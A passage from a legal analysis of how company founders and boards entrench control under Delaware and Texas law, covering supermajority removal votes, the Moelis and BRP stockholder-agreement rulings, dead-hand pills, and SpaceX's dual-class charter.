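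Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter, but not bylaws, to require a larger vote for any corporate action than the statute does. The difference makes some sense because stockholders vote on charter amendments, while Nutrisystem's board rewrote its bylaw alone. Courts have enforced such requirements. In a case that reached the Delaware Supreme Court in 1990, the Court of Chancery had held that National Intergroup's charter and bylaws required a supermajority to change the composition of its board.

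It is less certain that a charter can raise the vote needed to remove directors whose terms are not staggered. Strine wrote that neither the charter nor the bylaws could impair the stockholders' right of removal, and Olshan's *Delaware Right to Remove Directors* reads the VAALCO ruling just as broadly. A two-thirds requirement plainly impairs that right. But the statute expressly allows charters to require larger votes, whereas no section of it supported VAALCO's clause. A court would therefore probably uphold a two-thirds requirement in a charter, although Glasscock ruled only on one in a bylaw.

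### What a large majority requires

The effect of a supermajority rule depends on who has enough votes to block removal. If removal requires a fraction *t* of all the votes, any holder with more than 1 − *t* can block it alone, because everyone else together has less than *t*. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with just over a third of the votes can block removal.

That calculation assumes everyone votes. If the rule counts all outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting against. The fraction of votes cast that a proposal needs is the threshold divided by the turnout. At 80% turnout, a threshold of two-thirds of all shares requires 0.667 ÷ 0.8, or 83% of the votes cast. Lower turnout also reduces the stake an opponent needs to block the proposal, which is the difference between the turnout and the threshold.

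| Votes required, out of all shares | Stake that blocks if everyone votes | Votes cast that must be in favour at 80% turnout | Stake that blocks at 80% turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 50% | More than 62.5% | 30% |
| Two-thirds | Just over 33.3% | 83.3% | Just over 13.3% |
| 80% | Just over 20% | 100% | Any vote against |
| 85% | Just over 15% | Cannot be met | None needed |

With a fifth of the shares absent, as at an ordinary meeting, a founder with 14% of the stock could block a removal that requires two-thirds of all shares. An 85% requirement could not be met even if every share present voted for removal, though a lawyer drafting a charter can present it as demanding but reachable. The same arithmetic applies to the supermajority thresholds that the AI company Anthropic has written into its governance.

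Even the statute's simple majority is harder to reach than a majority of the votes cast, because section 141(k) counts all shares entitled to vote. During the fight over Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, stockholders passed a bylaw that moved the annual meeting forward and cut the sitting directors' terms by eight months. The Delaware Supreme Court noted in 2010 that only 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote had approved it, which was enough to pass the bylaw but not to remove a director. The court struck the bylaw down because it cut the terms short.

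High thresholds could do more damage in elections than in removals. If a company required 85% of all shares to elect a director, every annual meeting might end without a winner, leaving the incumbents in office. The statute sets no fixed percentage for elections, so a challenger would probably have to argue that such a rule is unfair.

### Acting before the vote comes in

At the end of 1987 Blasius Industries, which owned about 9% of Atlas Corporation, asked the other stockholders to expand Atlas's board from seven seats to fifteen, the most its charter allowed, and to fill the eight new seats with Blasius's candidates. The board immediately added two seats and filled them itself. Blasius could then win at most six seats, a minority.

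Atlas's directors had the power to add board seats, and Chancellor William Allen accepted that they honestly believed Blasius's plans would hurt the company. In July 1988, he still set aside their decision to add seats. Directors can overrule stockholders' preferences in business decisions, but Allen reasoned that they cannot do so on who the directors should be, since that would let them decide whether they stay in charge. His reasoning led to the "compelling justification" test, which was later used against Toll Brothers in Carmody.

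Judges found this test awkward, and some on the Court of Chancery thought it described a conclusion they had already reached on other grounds. Debevoise's *Delaware Clarifies Standard for Reviewing Board Interference with Election Contests* (2023) explains that the Supreme Court has now made it part of the *Unocal* test for takeover defences.

The court ruled for the board in a dispute over control of UIP, a real estate services company. Marion Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of the company. They could not agree on directors, so the existing board stayed on, and Coster asked the court to appoint a custodian to end the deadlock. The board then sold new stock to a long-serving employee who was also a director. The sale diluted Coster's stake, broke the deadlock and made the request for a custodian pointless (Youngwood, Waldman and colleagues, 2023, *Reviewing Board Action Interfering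 With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights*).

The directors argued that they had long planned to give the employee a stake, and that appointing a custodian with broad powers might have let clients cancel contracts the company depended on. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Board Action that Has a Disenfranchising Effect*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the Court of Chancery found the directors had acted mainly for proper reasons and had compelling justifications. Seitz (2023) affirmed that decision for the Supreme Court in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*.

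This result is uncomfortable because the directors who benefited from the deadlock were allowed to choose how it ended. Its best defence is that Coster lost less than Blasius would have. A holder of exactly half the votes can stop an election but can't win one, so the sale took away Coster's veto, whereas Atlas's board had tried to stop a majority from taking control.

Seitz (2024) restated the new test a year later in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech Inc*. The threat must be real, and the directors' motives must not be selfish or disloyal. Directors cannot claim that stockholders need protecting because the board knows best. If they satisfy this first part, their response must go no further than the threat requires, and it must not deprive stockholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a certain way. A court would almost certainly decide *Blasius* the same way under this test, since the threat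 that worried Atlas's board was that stockholders might choose the wrong directors.

### A bad bylaw and a bad reason for one

*Kellner* concerned the nomination of directors. An annual election removes nobody if the incumbents are the only candidates. Boards can partly control who runs against them by using advance notice bylaws, which state what a stockholder must disclose before nominating anyone.

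AIM ImmunoTech, a Florida drug developer with four directors, had good reason to want disclosure. A group of unhappy investors, including two men convicted of crimes such as wire fraud and insider trading, had tried twice to nominate candidates. One of the nominations came from a man who had never heard of AIM until a friend asked him to submit it. In March 2023 the board unanimously adopted much tougher bylaws. One required nominators to disclose certain agreements going back ten years, including agreements to advise on investments in any public company. Another, about share ownership, was a single sentence of 1,099 words. AIM's chairman testified that if the directors had read the bylaws line by line, they "would still be in the meeting". That August, Ted Kellner, a major stockholder, made a third attempt to nominate candidates. The board rejected his notice under the new bylaws and told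 him it was too late to submit another.

The trial judge declared four of the six disputed bylaws invalid because they were unreasonable. Seitz held that this confused whether a bylaw is valid with whether a board may enforce it. A court presumes that a bylaw is valid, and a challenger must show that it could not operate lawfully in any circumstances, not just that it would be unfair in some. Only the 1,099-word sentence failed this test, because it was unintelligible. The other five bylaws were lawful on their face, but the board could not enforce them. Although it had a real interest in honest disclosure, it had adopted them mainly to defeat Kellner's campaign and keep control.

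The distinction affects what a stockholder has to prove. An invalid bylaw is void from the start, and a stockholder can show this by comparing its text with the statute, as with VAALCO's and Nutrisystem's rules. To show that a valid bylaw is unenforceable, a stockholder needs a live dispute and evidence of what the directors were trying to do. If another company adopted the wording of AIM's five valid bylaws when no challenger was in sight, it might well be able to enforce them. Such amendments are common. Seitz cites a count of more than 685 companies that amended their advance notice bylaws in response to a change in the federal proxy voting rules.

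Kellner won his legal argument but still failed to get his candidates on the ballot. Conventus Law's *U.S. M&A Newsletter* (2024) explains that the court gave him no further relief because he and his nominees had been deceptive. The AIM directors kept their seats even though they had breached their duty. An improper rule can therefore still keep directors in office if the people challenging it also behaved badly.

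### A permanent seat for the chief executive

Suppose a company's charter makes the chief executive a director for as long as they hold that office, and bars stockholders from removing them from the board. Under *Rohe*, the executive would still have to stand for election to the board every year, or every three years if the board was staggered. The bar on removal would also be invalid. Without a staggered board, stockholders could remove the executive from the board without cause, as VAALCO's investors could. With a staggered board they would need cause, but no charter can take away their power to remove a director for cause. These rules would apply even if every investor had read the clause before buying shares.

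A lawyer who knew these cases would not repeat Nutrisystem's mistake of putting a two-thirds removal vote in the bylaws. The same term in the charter might survive, and at 85% it could make removal impossible in practice, though the executive would still face elections. If the board adopted the term during a contest, a court could refuse to enforce it under *Coster* and *Kellner*. The review of motives is weakest if the founder wrote the term years earlier, before there were any outside stockholders, because there would be no contest and no obvious bad motive to prove.

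Special stock can achieve nearly the same result with less legal risk. The Delaware Code allows a charter to let one class of stock elect a director for whatever term the charter states. If the charter set a twenty-year term, a chief executive who owned the whole class could elect themselves to it, and the other stockholders could remove them only for cause. None of these cases tested a term that long.

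The executive may not need a board seat. The Code also lets a charter assign some of the board's powers to people who are not directors, and section 141(k) covers only directors. The section's wording would not cover a chief executive who had no board seat but held the board's power to approve budgets under the charter.

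## Can a contract give one person a lasting veto over the board?

A controller who expects to lose the stockholders' votes can, while still in charge, sign a contract in which the company promises not to take certain steps without the controller's consent. The promise binds every later board. In February 2024, a Delaware judge struck down most of such a contract at the investment bank Moelis & Company. The state legislature authorised such contracts within months, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling without deciding whether the judge had been right.

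### Eighteen permissions

Ken Moelis founded the bank in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. One day before the shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. As Laster recounts, it listed eighteen kinds of action that the board could not take without Moelis's prior consent. These included borrowing or investing more than $20 million, paying a dividend, adopting the annual budget, selling the company, settling an important lawsuit, and changing the company's name, charter or bylaws. The board also needed his consent to appoint or remove senior officers, so as chief executive he could veto his own dismissal.

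Other terms limited the board to eleven seats unless Moelis agreed to more, and let him name candidates for a majority of them. The board had to nominate his candidates, recommend them to stockholders and replace any who left with another of his choices. Where stock exchange rules allowed, every committee had to include his candidates in the same proportion as the full board, so the directors needed his consent to set up a committee without them.

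The board had no right to end the agreement. Moelis needed about 4.5 million shares and at least 5% of the stock to keep all eighteen vetoes. He still met that condition in early 2024, with about 6.5% of the equity and rights to more. If he fell below 4.5 million shares, most of the vetoes would lapse, but as long as he kept at least half that number, he could still block the hiring or dismissal of a chief executive and any charter amendment that singled him out for harm.

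### A board that needs permission

A pension fund that owned Moelis stock sued in March 2023. It relied on section 141(a), the rule that had invalidated Quickturn's pill. Under that section, the board runs the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and neither contained the founder's rights.

The company's defence resembled Bainbridge's criticism of *Quickturn*. The company argued that if no clear line separates an exclusive supply contract from the founder's agreement, section 141(a) cannot forbid either. Laster compared this to the ancient puzzle about a heap of wheat. Removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, yet a heap is plainly different from a single grain. Judges decide such cases by comparing them with clear examples, and he considered this agreement a clear example of what the section forbids.

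Under his test, a court first decides whether a term belongs to the company's internal governance or to an ordinary commercial deal. The Moelis agreement was not part of a deal for a loan, goods or services. The founder and his entities were the only other parties, and their rights resembled those that usually come with preferred stock. Under a rule from the 1956 case *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a governance term is invalid if it removes "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own best judgment in managing the company.

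The company also argued that Moelis could only refuse proposals, not make the board act. Laster answered that someone who can refuse almost every proposal is the one who decides. He struck down the eighteen vetoes as a group, without ruling on whether a shorter list would survive. He also invalidated the limit on board seats, the committee term, and the duties to recommend Moelis's candidates and fill vacancies with them. Moelis could still name candidates, and the company could still put them on the ballot and help them get elected.

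Laster conceded, in a point that later became important, that Moelis could have obtained most of these rights lawfully through the charter. Even in 2024, the board could have issued Moelis a single "golden share" of preferred stock with similar powers, because it already had authority to create preferred stock and the terms of such a share become part of the charter. Laster accepted that some people would find it bizarre for the law to forbid these rights in a contract but allow them in a charter. For a founder who writes both documents before any outsider owns stock, the two routes differ mainly in paperwork.

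### The legislature's answer

Agreements like this had become common, and the legislature responded quickly. Section 122(18), in force since August 1, 2024, lets companies grant consent rights by contract to current and future stockholders, and section 141(a) no longer prevents this. The term must be one that a charter could lawfully contain, and it must not break any other mandatory rule, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*.

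A contract can now give Moelis his vetoes if a charter could have. But these contracts are subject to the same limits as charters, which rule out directors for life and protect the right to inspect a company's books. In 1968, a Delaware court refused to let a charter reserve that right for holders of 25% of the stock.

The law is less certain for mergers and charter amendments, because the statute requires the board to act before the stockholders vote. Laster noted that earlier cases had left it unclear whether even a charter could require one stockholder's permission before the board acts. A lawyer can avoid the problem by giving the founder's class of stock its own vote after the board has approved a merger.

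The section sets no minimum stake or expiry date, so a founder could sell nearly all their stock and keep the vetoes if the contract allows it.

### Void or voidable

The new section did not affect lawsuits already pending, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss) reports that the Supreme Court ruled for the company because the fund had waited nine years after the signing to sue.

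Whether delay can defeat a claim depends on whether the challenged act is void or voidable. A void act has no legal effect, nobody can ratify it, and a challenger can attack it at any time. A voidable act stands until someone challenges it successfully, and a court can reject the challenge under the defence of laches if the challenger waited unreasonably long. Laster had held that terms in breach of section 141(a) are void, which made the delay irrelevant.

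The Supreme Court disagreed. Its test is whether the company had any lawful way to reach the same arrangement, whatever method it actually used (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026). If it did, the company could have cured the defect, so the term is only voidable. The challenger must show that no lawful way existed, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Delaware High Court Finds Investor Pact Suit Delay Fatal, Clarifies Void/Voidable Difference* (2026). The fund could not, since Moelis could have put his rights in the charter. A term that made a director permanent would be void under this test, because no Delaware document can do that. DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) gives fraud and waste as other examples of void acts.

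Because the terms were only voidable, the fund's delay defeated its claim. The claim arose in April 2014, when the parties signed the agreement. Courts use the three-year limit for contract claims as a guide (HSF Kramer, 2026), so the fund was about six years late. The fund argued that the agreement was a continuing wrong because it restricted the board every day. The justices replied that signing it was a single event with lasting effects. They also presumed that having to defend such an old decision would harm the company. They did not rule on section 141(a), so neither court held that the eighteen vetoes were lawful.

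### When the deadline passes before the harm

The Moelis agreement in effect became secure in April 2017, when the time for challenging it ran out and nobody had sued. A lawsuit before then would have achieved little, because Moelis held a majority of the votes and could elect the directors he wanted anyway. The vetoes began to matter when he lost that majority in February 2021, nearly four years after the deadline.

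Other founders' contracts are likely to follow the same pattern, because they are meant to preserve control after the founder has sold stock. If founders sell slowly, the deadline will usually pass first. Investors who buy later don't get a new period, because the period starts when the contract is signed.

A reasonable argument for the court's rule, apart from the notice that investors had in 2014, is that a contract would be worth little to its holder if any stockholder could overturn it after twenty years. This argument is stronger for a loan, which the company eventually repays, than for a veto that matters more as its holder's stake shrinks.

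The ruling also makes early lawsuits less attractive. Jones Day reports in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) that the court cancelled a $6 million fee award because the fund had lost the benefit the fee was based on. A stockholder now has to find lawyers willing to challenge a veto within about three years, probably before it has done visible damage. Cooley expects such challenges to become harder, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026).

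The test may also apply to bylaws. Nutrisystem's bylaw requiring a two-thirds vote to remove directors was illegal, but the same requirement might have been lawful in a charter. If so, a court could now treat the bylaw as voidable and reject a late challenge. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Moelis' Void/Voidable Distinction May Affect Advance Notice Bylaw Challenges* advises stockholders to contest invalid nomination bylaws promptly for this reason.

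### The chairman's son

Three months after his Moelis ruling, Laster decided *Wagner v. BRP Group, Inc* (2024), a case about a founder's power to protect a chief executive. Lowry Baldwin had founded BRP, an insurance business, with his son Trevor and two partners. The pre-listing owners held about 70% of the votes after the company went public in October 2019, and 23% when Ruby Wagner, a stockholder, sued in February 2023. But until they fell below 10%, their contract required Lowry's approval for any hiring, dismissal or other significant decision about senior officers. Lowry was chairman and Trevor was chief executive, so the board could not fire Trevor without his father's approval.

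The company said the board was still free to act because it could always break the contract. Laster tested this by imagining that the board dismissed Trevor. Lowry could go to court the same day for an emergency order, and the company had already conceded in the contract that a breach would cause him irreparable harm, which is the hardest thing to prove. If the directors ignored the order, the court could hold them in contempt or appoint a receiver to carry it out. Offering damages would not help if Lowry preferred to have the contract enforced.

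The directors could not rely on their duty to stockholders either. Delaware courts do not release directors from a valid contract just because it has become bad for the company. Lowry would have to act in good faith, so he could not refuse out of spite, but he could refuse if he honestly believed that Trevor was the best person for the job. The company might argue that Lowry owed fiduciary duties of his own, but Laster compared its chances to playing a pair of eights in poker. Section 122(18) has now made many of these contracts valid, and Laster's analysis shows how hard they are to escape.

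Laster found the officer veto invalid under section 141(a) because choosing and dismissing senior officers is among a board's most important tasks. He also found that it violated section 142, which requires a company to choose its officers as the bylaws prescribe or as the board or another governing body determines, and to fill vacancies as the bylaws provide. BRP's bylaws let the board remove any officer with or without cause, and neither the bylaws nor the charter gave Lowry a say in the decision.

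In May 2023, Lowry agreed to consent to anything that all eight independent directors approved. Laster held that this cured the problem under section 141(a), because the directors could now overrule Lowry, though only by a demanding procedure. But it did not cure the breach of section 142, because the bylaws still did not authorise his role. Lowry also kept his veto if even one independent director voted no or stayed away.

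Section 122(18) would probably validate an officer veto in a contract signed today, because a charter can specify how a company chooses its officers. Laster did not decide whether a charter could give an outside contract holder that power, so the objection under section 142 may still have some force.

In May 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed this ruling as well, in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). Wagner conceded that laches now barred her challenge to the terms themselves, since she had missed the three-year mark by less than four months. She asked to continue with an as-applied challenge, which targets a particular use of a right, but her complaint did not allege that anyone had ever used the veto.

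Stockholders can still try to sue when a founder refuses consent, but a refusal may never come, because a board that knows Lowry would protect Trevor has little reason to propose firing him. Toll Brothers' stockholder could sue early because a dead-hand provision does harm from the day a board adopts it. Under the 2026 rulings, that reasoning also works against stockholders, because if the wrong is complete on the first day, the time for suing starts then too.

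### A way back for the dead hand

Brian Quinn thinks section 122(18) may have revived the dead-hand pill. *Quickturn* relied on section 141(a), which makes an exception for whatever the rest of the statute allows, and the statute now includes section 122(18). Laster has taken up the argument.

Suppose a board facing a hostile bidder signs a contract with a friendly stockholder and promises not to cancel the pill unless the directors now in office agree. Section 122(18) lets a company make its actions depend on the consent of specified people, who may include current or future directors. If stockholders then elect the bidder's candidates, the new board can't cancel the pill without the former directors' consent. The old dead hand pills restricted new boards in the same way, but here the company can cite a statute that allows the restriction.

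The argument has a weak point, because the contract can contain only what a charter could, and *Quickturn* left open whether a charter could contain a dead-hand provision. A consent right reserved for particular directors also resembles the unequal powers that troubled the judge in the Toll Brothers case, but giving the veto to the friendly stockholder would avoid that problem.

Fiduciary duty is the more important limit. Directors must still act loyally when they sign a contract under the new section, so a court could still apply the *Unocal* test for takeover defences. A contract signed during a takeover fight would probably fail that test, because its obvious purpose would be to defeat an election.

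A founder who signs the same contract before listing the company is much safer, because there is no bidder to resist and Delaware directors owe no duties to people who have not yet bought stock. If nobody sues in the first three years, the founder can also argue that a later suit comes too late, a defense called laches. Neither of the Supreme Court's 2026 decisions interpreted section 122(18), because both lawsuits began before it took effect.

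### Making removal expensive

A contract can also make removal expensive without forbidding it. Some loan agreements let the lender demand early repayment if the directors in office at the signing, together with successors they approve, no longer form a majority of the board. The stockholders can elect anyone they like, but the company may then have to refinance its debt.

Suppose a company owes $400 million at 5% interest with four years to run, and its lenders can demand repayment at 101% of the amount owed if the board changes. New loans now cost the company 8%. If challengers win the election and the lenders demand their money, the costs are:

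| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment premium | 1% of $400 million | $4 million |
| Fees on the new loan | 1.5% of $400 million | $6 million |
| Extra interest | 3% of $400 million, for four years | $48 million |
| Total | | $58 million |

With 40 million shares trading at $20, that is $1.45 a share, or about 7% of the company's value. A stockholder who thinks the challengers would make the company 5% more valuable should vote for the incumbents. If the company can't find a new lender at all, electing the challengers could bankrupt it.

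If new loans cost only 4%, the lenders would usually not demand early repayment, because they would be giving up a good interest rate for a small premium. The term therefore does the most harm when the company's credit has worsened since it borrowed. Stockholders in such a company often have reason to want new directors.

Such a term would probably pass Laster's test for section 141(a) because the lender supplies money under a commercial contract. Stockholders would have to argue that the directors agreed to it disloyally, to protect their own seats. Even if they proved that, a court might not cancel the term, since Delaware courts generally let the other party keep its contract rights unless it knowingly helped the directors breach their duty.

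The wording of the exception for approved successors matters a great deal. If the incumbents can approve the challengers for the loan's purposes while still campaigning against them, they can remove the threat of repayment before the vote. Refusing to do so is a new decision, and a court can review whether they made it loyally. Under a harsher version, the incumbents can never approve directors who first won their seats in a contested election, so only the lender can waive the term.

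## How do super-voting shares make a founder unremovable, and why does the law allow it?

A veto contract like Ken Moelis's lets a founder block decisions after losing the stockholders' votes. Super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than the shares the public buys, can prevent that loss. Delaware's courts let a company have both classes of stock, called a dual-class structure, even though they reject dead-hand pills. The strongest current example comes from Texas, where SpaceX's 2026 charter gives Elon Musk most of the votes and also protects him in ways that would outlast his majority.

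### How little stock is enough

Suppose special shares carry *k* votes each and ordinary shares carry one. A founder owns a fraction *x* of the company, all of it in special shares, and everyone else holds ordinary shares. The founder then has *kx* votes against 1 − *x* for the others, which is a majority when *kx* > 1 − *x*. Rearranged, the founder needs

*x* > 1/(*k* + 1).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs just over one eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%, to hold a majority of the votes. In a company with 1,100 shares, a founder with 101 ten-vote shares has 1,010 votes, while the other 999 shares have 999 votes in total.

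Non-voting shares lower the minimum further. If they make up a fraction *n* of the equity, the founder needs to hold only (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of it.

| Votes per special share | Minimum stake for a majority | Minimum if half the equity has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The founder needs a larger stake to hold a majority of the votes if other people also own special shares. Suppose special shares, including the founder's, make up 20% of the equity and carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. Every 100 shares then have 280 votes, so the founder needs more than 14% of the equity, all in special shares.

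The formula also shows how much new stock a company can sell before its founder loses a voting majority. A founder with 20% of the equity in ten-vote shares has 71% of the votes. The company could sell 119 new ordinary shares for every 100 shares it already has, and the founder would still have a majority. This is a great advantage for AI companies because they need so much capital.

### Why courts accept unequal votes

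Delaware's rule of one vote per share is only a default. The charter of the Providence and Worcester Company, a railroad, gave each stockholder one vote a share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 shares after that, so someone with 10,000 shares had about 547 votes. The trustees of Penn Central, a bankrupt railroad with a large holding, argued that shares of the same class had to carry equal votes. In *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker* (1977), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the charter. It reasoned that the charter limited the votes of large stockholders, not the shares themselves, which would carry full votes if a small holder owned them.

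This scheme reduced the voting power of large owners, whereas super-voting shares usually increase it for one of them. But the case established that a Delaware charter can allocate votes out of proportion to money invested, and the same reasoning supports founders' super-voting shares.

*Williams v. Geier* (1996) went further, because the company changed its voting rules after outsiders had invested. Cincinnati Milacron, a machine-tool maker, amended its charter to give every existing share ten votes. A share dropped to one vote when it was sold and regained the other nine only after the buyer had held it for three years. The Geier family and its allies held more than half of the stock and seldom sold, so their percentage of the votes would grow as other people traded. A minority stockholder asked the Delaware Supreme Court to apply the strict tests for takeover defences and interference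 with voting. The court refused because the board had not acted alone. The directors had proposed the amendment and a majority of the stock had approved it, as the statute requires, and that approval counted even though the family's own votes were enough to pass it.

Dead-hand pills lack both features that made these arrangements lawful. A board adopts a pill by itself, often after stockholders have bought their shares. A dead-hand pill also leaves newly elected directors with less power than their predecessors, which was the objection in *Quickturn*. Super-voting shares do not reduce a board's powers, so directors elected by a founder's votes can cancel a pill or sell the company on their first day. The shares only affect who gets elected, which the statute leaves largely to the charter.

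Super-voting shares protect a founder much more strongly, though. Toll Brothers' provision covered one decision and would have expired after ten years, while a founder's special shares can decide every election for as long as they exist. Delaware law allows these shares even though it forbids the weaker Toll Brothers provision, because legality depends more on how a company adopted a rule than on how firmly the rule entrenches anyone.

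That makes sense if stockholders really consented. People who buy newly listed shares can refuse or offer less, so their consent means something, although a fund that tracks an index has little choice. The consent in *Williams* meant much less, because minority holders had bought shares with equal votes and could not have stopped the amendment even if all had voted against it.

The New York Stock Exchange refused for decades to list companies with unequal voting rights, but it relaxed this policy in the 1980s as takeovers spread and rival markets competed for listings. In 1988 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted Rule 19c-4. The rule barred exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of their existing stockholders. A federal appeals court struck it down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The court held that Congress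 had let the SEC regulate disclosure and voting procedure, but had left the distribution of votes within companies to the states. The exchanges later adopted similar rules themselves.

Even if the rule had survived, it would have let companies go public with two classes of stock carrying unequal votes. A founder who writes the charter before selling shares to the public can therefore set voting rights almost freely.

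### Musk's share of SpaceX

SpaceX sold Class A shares to the public in June 2026. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of which Musk holds, carry ten. According to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), the final prospectus gives Musk 82.4% of the votes, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) confirms that they used it in full, so 82.3% is the best figure for the day the sale closed.

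The 85.1% figure comes from the ownership table in the preliminary prospectus, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It covers holdings before the sale and includes 350 million shares that Musk could acquire by exercising options. Fortune reported 79%, which is lower than any of the company's figures.

Based on the share counts in the preliminary prospectus, Musk owned about 46% of the equity after the sale. This includes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he will fully own only if the company meets performance targets and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes.

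### A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive

Most founders with super-voting shares keep control by winning board elections. If the board dismisses such a founder as chief executive, the founder can replace the directors, but that takes time and happens in public, and somebody else runs the company in the meantime.

SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the Texas equivalent of a Delaware charter, removes that risk for Musk. It makes him chairman and chief executive for as long as he is willing to serve. Dismissing him from either post, or from the board, takes a majority of the Class B votes as well as any required board approval. Even if every other director thought him unfit, they could not dismiss him without his own votes.

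The charter also protects Musk's choice of colleagues and successors. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine, and only they can remove those directors. If one of those seats becomes vacant, the Class B holders or the remaining Class B directors fill it. Both classes elect the other directors together, so for now Musk's votes decide those seats as well.

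Changing any of these terms, merging the company, or selling it also takes a majority of the Class B votes. Where Texas law would require a larger majority for other decisions, the charter requires only a simple majority of the votes. A founder who sold shares until they held only 51% of the votes would therefore lose very little power.

Part of the removal clause would probably be invalid in Delaware. In the case of the seven named directors, Strine held that every voting stockholder can take part in removing a director for cause. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so that ruling does not bind it. This hardly matters while Musk has 82% of the votes, but it would if he sold most of his shares.

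SpaceX's charter may have a gap, because it requires a Class B vote for amendments and mergers but does not mention conversion into another state's corporation. In the Trade Desk case, the company avoided a supermajority requirement by converting instead of amending its charter. Opponents could do little with this gap, though, because a conversion normally has to start with the board, and Class B elects most of the board.

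### Losing the majority and keeping the company

When Musk sells a Class B share to an outsider, it becomes a Class A share with one vote. *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that he could therefore reduce his stake considerably without weakening his control. He has a financial reason to sell, since SpaceX shares probably make up most of his wealth.

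The preliminary prospectus implies that other people held about 477 million Class B shares out of 13.2 billion shares in total. If they kept theirs, and Musk sold his Class A shares first, these would be the limits:

| What Musk wants to keep | Votes he needs | Approximate minimum stake |
|---|---|---|
| Control of every ordinary stockholder vote | A majority of all votes | 12% of the equity |
| The power to elect most directors and block his own removal | A majority of Class B votes | 3.6% of the equity |

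At the lower limit he would have only about 22% of the votes. The other stockholders could easily outvote him when both classes vote together, but he would still choose most of the board and could not be dismissed as chief executive.

Both minimums fall if other Class B holders convert or sell. They have little reason to keep their extra votes, because Musk would outvote them anyway. The Harvard article adds that the company could speed this up by offering them, say, 1.1 Class A shares for each Class B share. The charter that took effect at the closing authorises fewer Class B shares than the prospectus listed as outstanding, so some holders may have converted already. The company can issue new Class B shares only to Musk and the relatives, trusts and other recipients that the charter permits, so it cannot dilute his stake in the class by selling to outsiders.

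Suppose Class B shrinks to 2% of the equity. Out of every 1,000 shares, 20 are then Class B, with 200 votes in total, and 980 are Class A, with 980 votes. Someone with 10 of the 20 Class B shares owns 1% of the company and has 100 of the 1,180 votes, about 8.5%. If everyone else voted to dismiss Musk, the motion would still fail, because it needs more than half of the Class B votes. With 11 of the 20 Class B shares, the same person could also elect most of the board.

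In general, if Class B is a fraction *b* of the equity, half of the class has 5*b*/(1 + 9*b*) of the votes. This voting power approaches zero as the class shrinks, but the power to block removal stays the same. The power to elect most of the board lasts until no Class B shares remain.

Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie quoted an early version of the filing, which warned that Musk could keep control of the board if he retained "a significant portion" of his Class B shares for an extended period. The warning is accurate but mild, because the majority of Class B shares he needs could become a very small part of the company.

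### No expiry date

The charter does not end these rights after a set number of years or when Musk's stake falls below some minimum. His Class B shares do not convert if he resigns, becomes incapacitated or dies. Ken Moelis's special shares, by contrast, lose their extra votes in all of those cases. At SpaceX, a Class B share converts only if its holder chooses to convert it or transfers it to someone the charter does not permit.

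Permitted recipients include spouses and former spouses, parents, grandparents, descendants, siblings and siblings' descendants, and companies and trusts that these people own or benefit from. Each new holder may pass the shares on to relatives in turn, so the class could in principle last as long as the company. Pledging Class B shares to a lender as security does not convert them, but they would normally convert if the lender seized them.

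Permitted trusts do not have to benefit the family. A trust can serve a purpose that a Class B holder defined, and its trustee can be a professional trust company, which can outlive any individual trustee. The wording therefore appears to let Musk leave control of SpaceX to trustees who must follow his written instructions after his death.

His protection as chief executive would end when he died, because that clause names him. But the heirs or trustees who received his shares could elect most of the directors and so decide who replaced him.

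### The investors' case and the company's

CalPERS, California's public pension fund, and two New York officials objected to the arrangement before SpaceX published its registration statement on May 20. They relied on press reports, but Fortune found that the statement contained every provision they criticised. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members include large pension funds, wrote to the company in June. CII (2026) objected to the ten-vote shares and to the right to elect 51% of the board, which does not depend on the extra votes and lasts as long as any Class B share exists. It also criticised the lack of an expiry date.

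CII was right to treat unequal votes and the Class B board seats separately, because the seats give Musk the stronger protection. If the company gave every share one vote but kept those seats, he would still choose most of the directors.

Another objection is that SpaceX's prospectus, according to an article in ProMarket, does not identify who would control Musk's shares if he died or became incompetent. This weakens the usual legal defence of super-voting shares, which is that buyers knew what they were getting. Investors knew that Musk, who was 54, would control the company, but they were not told who might control it after him, so they could hardly have priced that risk.

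In its preliminary prospectus, SpaceX defends its takeover protections in general terms, saying it expects them to discourage coercive or inadequate bids and make bidders negotiate, which could lead to better offers. That is a reasonable argument for a poison pill, but it explains little at SpaceX, where Musk has 82% of the votes and no bidder can outvote him. The removal clause matters only when SpaceX's own board wants to remove Musk.

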